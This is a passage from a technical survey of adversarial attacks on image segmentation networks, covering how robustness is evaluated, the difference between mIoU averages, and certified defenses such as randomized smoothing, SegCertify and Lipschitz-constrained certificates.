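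No attack was strongest in every test. On Cityscapes, with the DeepLabv3 network design, PAdam-Cos did the most damage to the ordinary network and to all three half-clean ones. The Jensen-Shannon attack from SEA did the most damage after all-attacked PGD training, and the cross-entropy version of PAdam-Cos did the most after all-attacked SegPGD training. The choice of attack could determine whether a network looked robust. DDC-AT's mIoU fell from 49.6% to 45.3% under dense adversary generation with the smaller step, but to 0.6% under PAdam-Cos.

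### Good attack losses and training

Croce and colleagues also tested whether losses that make better attacks make better defenses when used for training. Their new losses gave no improvement over cross-entropy. They expected this, since the property that makes the Jensen-Shannon loss useful for attacks also makes it bad for learning.

The Jensen-Shannon loss gives little weight to badly misclassified pixels, and masked cross-entropy gives them none. This helps an attacker, but a network trained to minimize either loss gets little or no correction for its worst mistakes.

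This explanation applies to the loss that updates the network's weights. The training attack can use a different loss, as in SegPGD-AT, and the evidence for that is more favorable. In the tests by Halmosi and colleagues, replacing PGD with SegPGD in all-attacked training raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 20 points for both network designs on both datasets. Pooled mIoU also rose in all four cases, though by only about half a point on Pascal VOC. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small gains may be noise, but the gains of 18 and 20 points on Cityscapes are hard to explain that way. A better attack loss may help most when the training attack has only three steps.

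### Two averages and the small objects

Halmosi and colleagues also asked how evaluators should average mIoU. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, and counts $TP_{cn}$, $FP_{cn}$ and $FN_{cn}$ for class $c$ in image $n$, they compare

$$\mathrm{CmIoU}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})},\qquad \mathrm{NmIoU}=\frac1{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}} .$$

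CmIoU is the usual score pooled over all images, and NmIoU is the average of the single-image scores. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels, and an attack makes the model miss only the small one. The pooled IoU for birds is then 10,000/10,100, or 99%, while the average over the two images is 50%.

The two scores lead to very different conclusions about the robust networks of Croce and colleagues. The table gives clean and attacked scores on Pascal VOC, in percent. "Tiny" and "small" are backbone sizes.

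| Network | Accuracy | CmIoU | NmIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-AT, tiny | 92.8 → 71.8 | 72.1 → 32.8 | 74.1 → 13.2 |
| PIR-AT, small | 93.1 → 70.6 | 73.5 → 32.7 | 75.1 → 12.9 |
| SegPGD, all attacked, PSPNet | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 36.1 → 13.3 |

Under attack, the PIR-AT networks score more than five times as high as the PSPNet on the pooled measure, but all three score about the same on the image average. Halmosi and colleagues call this a size bias because the PIR-AT networks preserve large objects but lose small ones, which have little effect on pooled counts. Their example images fit this account, since small birds disappear completely and a large one is better preserved.

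But lost objects can't explain the whole drop. If a photograph contains one object and is 74% background, a network that labels every pixel background gets an IoU of 74% for the background and 0% for the object, which averages to 37%. With two objects of different classes, the average is 25%. An average of 13% therefore requires other errors too.

False classes are a likely cause. Most classes don't occur in a given photograph, and when a class is missing from both the prediction and the truth, the NmIoU formula divides zero by zero. The program must leave such classes out of the average, since the clean scores are high. But a single stray pixel labeled "sheep" would add sheep to the average with an IoU of zero. If background and bird each have an IoU of 0.9, the image scores 90%. Stray pixels labeled as three absent classes would lower that to 1.8/5, or 36%, without erasing anything.

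A result in the paper's supplement supports the same conclusion. ALMA prox lowered the tiny network's accuracy only from 92.8% to 90.6% and its CmIoU from 72.1% to 64.7%, but its NmIoU fell from 74.1% to 19.3%. A loss of about two points of accuracy seems too small to cover enough small objects to explain that drop. The size bias may well be real, but scores grouped by object size would be better evidence for it than the gap between the two averages.

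### How far the retests reach

The retests are much stronger than the original tests, but they don't all measure the same thing. Xu and colleagues and *SegPGD* cut each image into overlapping tiles and average the predictions where tiles overlap. For clean images only, they also include the prediction for a mirrored copy in the average, which raises the clean score. Croce and colleagues resize each Pascal VOC image to 512 by 512 pixels and use the central 473 by 473. Halmosi and colleagues scale one side to 512 pixels and keep the whole image. These choices affect even the clean scores. DDC-AT's clean mIoU on Pascal VOC is 75.9% with the first procedure and 67.5% with the last.

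On the strongest networks, the ten attacks did little more damage than SEA. For PIR-AT with the tiny backbone at 8/255, SEA left 71.7% accuracy and a pooled mIoU of 34.6%, and the ten attacks left 71.8% and 32.8%. A different selection rule might have lowered the pooled score further, because Halmosi and colleagues kept the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image, which isn't always the one that most lowers the pooled score, and none of their attacks weights pixels by class size. PIR-AT was also at a disadvantage in one respect, because it was trained with a budget of 4/255, half the test budget.

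The conclusion about SegPGD-AT is less certain than the one about DDC-AT. The original weights aren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own copies. They apparently used the three-step attack, so the seven-step version, the best in the original paper, has not been tested against either set of attacks. On clean Pascal VOC images, their half-clean PSPNet copy reached an mIoU of only 51.6%, 16 points below DDC-AT in the same test, although *SegPGD* had reported nearly equal scores for the two.

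Nearly all of this evidence comes from white-box attacks. These can make a defense that only hides its gradients look stronger than it is, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA has no black-box attack to detect this. White-box results can also overstate the danger from an attacker without access to the model. On ADE20K, perturbations built on an undefended network with a budget of 8/255 lowered a PIR-AT network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.6%. Perturbations built on a more similar, adversarially trained network lowered it to 63.1%, while SEA, with full access to the PIR-AT network, lowered it to 33.3%.

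The metrics may also fail to reflect the harm an attack does. On Pascal VOC, the tiny PIR-AT network under attack classified 71.8% of all pixels correctly, but only 53.0% of the pixels that belong to objects. Someone who relies on the network to find people or vehicles would care about the accuracy on object pixels.

### Reporting practice in 2026

Attacks on newer models are often optimized for one quantity and evaluated on another. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM3, a general-purpose model that finds and outlines whatever a user names, points to or puts a box around. SAM3 first uses a detector to estimate whether the requested object is present. The attack lowers the detector's presence scores, both for the whole frame and for individual candidates, and a second term disrupts the model's memory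 from one video frame to the next. The paper reports the attack's effect on mIoU.

The objective makes sense because an object the detector misses gets no outline, so its IoU is zero. Attacks that mute Whisper exploit a similar shortcut. When the user named the object, a single perturbation added to every video frame lowered the average mIoU of SAM3 and two variants from 70.2% to 4.6%. When the user drew a box on videos from a YouTube dataset, the average fell only from 77.9% to 37.3%. Attacking the presence score therefore works better for some kinds of request than for others, which an average over all requests would hide.

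Tests of ordinary segmentation models vary just as much. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues reported accuracy and mIoU after 300 attack steps, and Song and colleagues reported mIoU after ten. The history of DDC-AT shows that a ten-step score can be a poor measure of robustness.

A reader can interpret a robust score only if the evaluation gives the attack's loss, budget, step size and number of steps, and shows that adding steps no longer lowers the score. Croce and colleagues tested a longer search for SEA on a Pascal VOC network, where going from 300 to 500 steps lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points. Because extra steps can't make up for a poor loss, an evaluation also needs to use several losses and state the rule for choosing among their results.

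Evaluators should also state how they averaged the mIoU, how they treated absent classes and background, and how they resized or cropped the images. They should compute the clean score by the same procedure as the attacked one. It helps to include the score of a program that ignores the image, since on Pascal VOC that program gets 74% of the pixels right under any attack.

Finally, other researchers need the trained weights to check claims of robustness. They could overturn the claims for DDC-AT because its developers had released the networks, whereas the 19.2% reported for seven-step SegPGD-AT on Pascal VOC still rests on a 100-step cross-entropy attack.

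## 2020 to 2026: guarantees for whole outputs

DDC-AT's robust score fell each time someone ran a stronger attack. A certificate is a proven lower bound that holds against every attack within the budget, so stronger attacks can't reduce it. If an attack leaves a model with 70% accuracy and a certificate guarantees 60%, better attacks within the budget can lower the accuracy by at most 10 more points.

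### Voting over noisy copies

Most certificates for large networks use randomized smoothing, in the form given by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, the vote stays the same for every perturbation of length up to

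$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where a standard normal draw falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.32. The guarantee covers the voting model, not the original network. It also has a small chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, because the program estimates $p$ from samples.

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The certified lengths are short. A full Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million color values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by one brightness level gives a length of 9.8, and a budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 79. A certificate for a radius of 0.32 therefore gives almost no information about the attacks at 8/255 in the previous sections.

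### One vote per pixel

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the method to segmentation. Treating each possible label map as a single class doesn't work, because two noisy copies rarely produce the same map, so no map wins a majority. With separate votes for each pixel, one unstable pixel, perhaps on the edge of a car, can reduce the radius for the whole image to zero. Voting this way also requires a test for each pixel, and some of two million tests will almost certainly be wrong if each has a 0.1% chance of error.

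Their algorithm, SegCertify, abstains on unstable pixels. It guesses each pixel's class from 10 noisy copies of the image, then counts the votes for that class among new noisy copies, typically 100. The pixel keeps its class only if the votes show that the class's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. All pixels that keep their class share the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$.

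The simplest way to limit the chance of even one wrong guarantee in an image to $\alpha$ is to test each of the $N$ pixels at the stricter level $\alpha/N$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\tau=0.75$, a single pixel tested alone would need 89 of 100 votes. With this correction, each pixel in a Cityscapes image of 2.1 million pixels needs 98. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which starts with the clearest pixels and relaxes the level as they pass. Once 90% have passed, the next pixel needs only 97 votes. In practice, this choice added at most about 2 points to any score.

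The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images. The first three certified rows use full-size images. The last uses a higher threshold, 500 copies, and images reduced to a quarter of their width and height.

| Model | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Pixels without a class | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Network trained on noisy images | none | 91% | 57% | 0% | 0.5 |
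| SegCertify | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify | 0.22 | 78% | 43% | 20% | 93 |
| SegCertify | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| SegCertify, reduced images | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, so the last row has both a larger radius and a higher accuracy than the row above it. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.17 was 55% on full-size images.

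The accuracies are valid lower bounds, since a correct pixel with a certificate stays correct, but the mIoU figures are not. Fischer and colleagues leave undecided pixels, those where the model abstains, out of every predicted region, but an attack may give such a pixel a wrong class and so enlarge that class's union. Suppose that in the earlier image, with 90 road and 10 pedestrian pixels, the model certifies 80 road and 8 pedestrian pixels correctly and abstains on the rest. By their method, the IoU is 80/90 for road and 8/10 for pedestrian, so mIoU is 0.844. The certificate doesn't rule out an attack that turns the 10 undecided road pixels into pedestrian and the 2 undecided pedestrian pixels into road. The IoUs would then be 80/92 and 8/20, and mIoU would be 0.635. A valid bound would have to count undecided pixels as possible false positives for every class except their true one.

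### How far an output can move

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies the output as a whole. The method needs a distance $d$ between outputs, such as one minus the IoU of two regions. It runs the network on noisy copies of the input and looks for the smallest ball under $d$ that contains at least half of the outputs. The center of this ball is the smoothed output $\bar f(x)$.

Suppose a ball of radius $R$ around $\bar f(x)$ still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed perturbation. At a perturbed input $x'$, the smallest ball around $\bar f(x')$ contains at least half, so the two balls must share some output $z$. The radius of the smallest ball can't exceed $R$, and therefore

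$$d\big(\bar f(x),\bar f(x')\big)\;\le\; d\big(\bar f(x),z\big)+d\big(z,\bar f(x')\big)\;\le\;2R .$$

Finding the exact center can take too long, so the program uses the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the bound to $3R$. The ball must also cover far more than half of the outputs on the clean input, because an attack can reduce the share it covers. In the paper's settings, it must cover 87% for perturbations of length up to $\sigma$ and 98% for lengths up to $2\sigma$.

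The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two outputs is never more than the total distance through a third. The distance must also be symmetric, though it may be zero between different outputs. A weaker triangle inequality, in which the direct distance is at most $\gamma$ times the total distance through a third output, still gives a looser certificate. For a measure of how similar two images look to people, $\gamma$ is 2 and the bound grows from $3R$ to $10R$.

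One minus PCKh, the pose metric, fails this requirement for every $\gamma$. If a joint moves by 0.4 head sizes twice in the same direction, neither move counts as an error, but the combined move of 0.8 does. The distances for the two moves then sum to zero, while the distance from start to end is positive. The number of word edits between two transcripts satisfies both conditions.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. For face detection, they computed a guaranteed minimum IoU between the box that a smoothed detector drew on a perturbed image and the box it drew on the clean image. For perturbations of length up to 0.5, the median of this minimum over 50 images was 80%. The paper reports no attacks, so there is no upper bound on the worst-case IoU to compare with this guarantee.

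The certificate limits how far the output moves, so a detector that always draws the same box would get a perfect guarantee even if the box were wrong. But when $d$ is the task loss, the triangle inequality also bounds the error. If the clean box has an IoU of 0.9 with the true one and can move by at most 0.2, its IoU with the true box stays at least 0.7. If a 20-word transcript starts with one error and can change by at most three edits, its word error rate can't exceed 20%. The same argument could cover the mIoU of a single image, because averaging one minus IoU over the classes preserves the triangle inequality, provided a class missing from both label maps counts as perfect agreement. Kumar and Goldstein didn't try either of these uses.

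### One perturbation for every output

Counting the pixels or nodes that are individually certified is usually too pessimistic, because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation against each one. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the attacker to a single perturbation for all the outputs.

Suppose an input has three parts and a model makes three predictions. Each prediction depends on a different part and flips if that part changes. The attacker may change one part.

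| Part changed | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flips | same | same | 2 |
| 2 | same | flips | same | 2 |
| 3 | same | same | flips | 2 |

The attacker can flip any one of the predictions, so separate certificates guarantee none of them. But every row leaves two unchanged, so a collective certificate guarantees two, although it can't say which. In symbols, separate certificates give the left side of

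$$\sum_n \min_{x'} \mathbb{1}\big[f_n(x')=f_n(x)\big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\sum_n \mathbb{1}\big[f_n(x')=f_n(x)\big],$$

which is 0 here, and the right side is 2.

For real models, nobody can compute the right side exactly. Schuchardt and colleagues start from separate certificates, which give for each prediction $n$ the smallest number of changes $p_n$ that might flip it. Let $b_i$ be the number of changes to part $i$, let $\psi_{n,i}$ be 1 if prediction $n$ depends on part $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $t_n$ be 1 if prediction $n$ may have flipped. With $N$ predictions and a total budget of $r$ changes, the program solves

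$$\min_{b,t}\; N-\sum_n t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \psi_{n,i}\,b_i\ge p_n t_n, \qquad \sum_i b_i\le r .$$

In the example every $p_n$ is 1 and $r$ is 1, so only one $t_n$ can be 1 and the minimum is 2. On large graphs the program lets $b_i$ and $t_n$ be fractions. This gives the attacker extra freedom, so the guarantee remains valid. In the cases the researchers could check, the relaxation lowered the certified share by at most about 4 points. The exact version took up to 94 hours to solve, while the relaxed one usually takes seconds or minutes.

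They tested the method on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On the citation network Cora ML, separate certificates could guarantee half of the predictions against at most 6 deleted node features, while the collective certificate could guarantee half against 39. On Citeseer, another citation network, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius from 7 deletions to 352.

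That average is easy to misread. It weights each budget by the share of nodes still certified at that budget, so a small share of nodes certified at very large budgets can raise it greatly. If every node were certified up to 10 deletions and a tenth of them up to 1,000, the average would be 455, even though 90% of nodes would have no guarantee beyond 10.

The certificate counts unchanged predictions, including wrong ones. Counting only the nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack gives a lower bound on accuracy. The results can't be compared directly with the edge attacks of Geisler and colleagues, which may add edges as well as remove them. If the attacker may add edges, any node can become a neighbor of any other, so every prediction may depend on the whole graph and Schuchardt and colleagues' method loses its advantage. Fischer and colleagues raise a similar objection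 for images, since modern segmentation networks often use information from the entire image.

### Bounds on accuracy and on IoU

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by building the guarantee into the network. They constrain every layer so that an input change of length $\epsilon$ changes the whole list of output scores by a length of at most $L\epsilon$, for a known constant $L$. If a pixel's top score leads the next by $m$, the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score and raises the next by $m/2$ each, which has length $m/\sqrt2$. Changing the pixel's predicted class therefore takes an input change of length at least $R_i=m/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

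The pixels have to share the budget, because squared changes to different scores add up. An attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flipped}} R_i^2\le\epsilon^2 .$$

The program sorts the pixels by $R_i$ and counts how many can be flipped within the budget, starting with the smallest $R_i$. If 100 correct pixels each have $R_i=0.1$ and the budget is 0.2, separate certificates guarantee none of them, but the shared budget allows at most four flips, so accuracy stays at 96% or more. Unlike Schuchardt and colleagues' method, this works even if every pixel's prediction depends on the whole image.

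On Cityscapes, the constrained network's certified accuracy was 81.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, and each image took about 0.1 seconds. SegCertify on an unconstrained network reached 83.1% and 84.8%, with abstentions counted as errors, but took about a minute per image. The constrained network is faster but less accurate. Even a version trained for accuracy had an mIoU of 51.8% on clean images, compared with 64.6% for the same design without constraints, and its predictions were too fragile for useful certificates.

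Massena and colleagues also compare certificates with attacks on the same network, budget and norm. They ran three attacks on 500 photographs of cats and dogs and kept the lowest accuracy for each image. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens as the budget grows. One reason is that the certificate allows for every change in the scores up to a given length, including many that no change to the image could produce. The attacks may also have missed the worst case, so the results don't show which bound is closer to the true worst-case accuracy.

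The same approach directly bounds the IoU of one class, even though IoU is not a sum of per-pixel scores. Suppose the model correctly labels all 10 pixels of a class and the squared budget is 0.09, of which each miss uses 0.04 and each false positive uses 0.01. Two misses and one false positive give an IoU of 8/11, one miss and five false positives give 9/15, and nine false positives give 10/19. The program tries every such combination and keeps the lowest IoU, 0.526.

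For the "person" class on Cityscapes, the certified IoU was:

| Budget | Certified IoU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

At a budget of 0.1, their method guarantees more than 80% of the pixels but almost nothing about people. A low certificate doesn't mean an attack can do all the damage the certificate leaves possible. The figures may be slightly too high for their budgets, because the printed IoU formula omits the factor $1/\sqrt2$. If the program omits it too, each figure holds only for a budget about 30% smaller.

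*COMMIT* (2024) bounds IoU for detectors that combine several sensors. It starts from upper and lower limits on the position and size of the predicted box, then divides the smallest possible intersection with the true box by the largest possible union.

None of these papers gives a valid lower bound on mIoU over all classes, and none certifies a ranking score or word error rate. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) still builds on Fischer and colleagues' guarantee for separate pixels. Averaging Massena and colleagues' worst-case IoU over the classes would give a valid but loose bound on an image's mIoU, because it would let the attacker use the whole budget on each class. A tighter bound would have to divide one budget among all the classes and account for errors that lower the IoU of two classes at once, such as labeling a pedestrian pixel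 "road".
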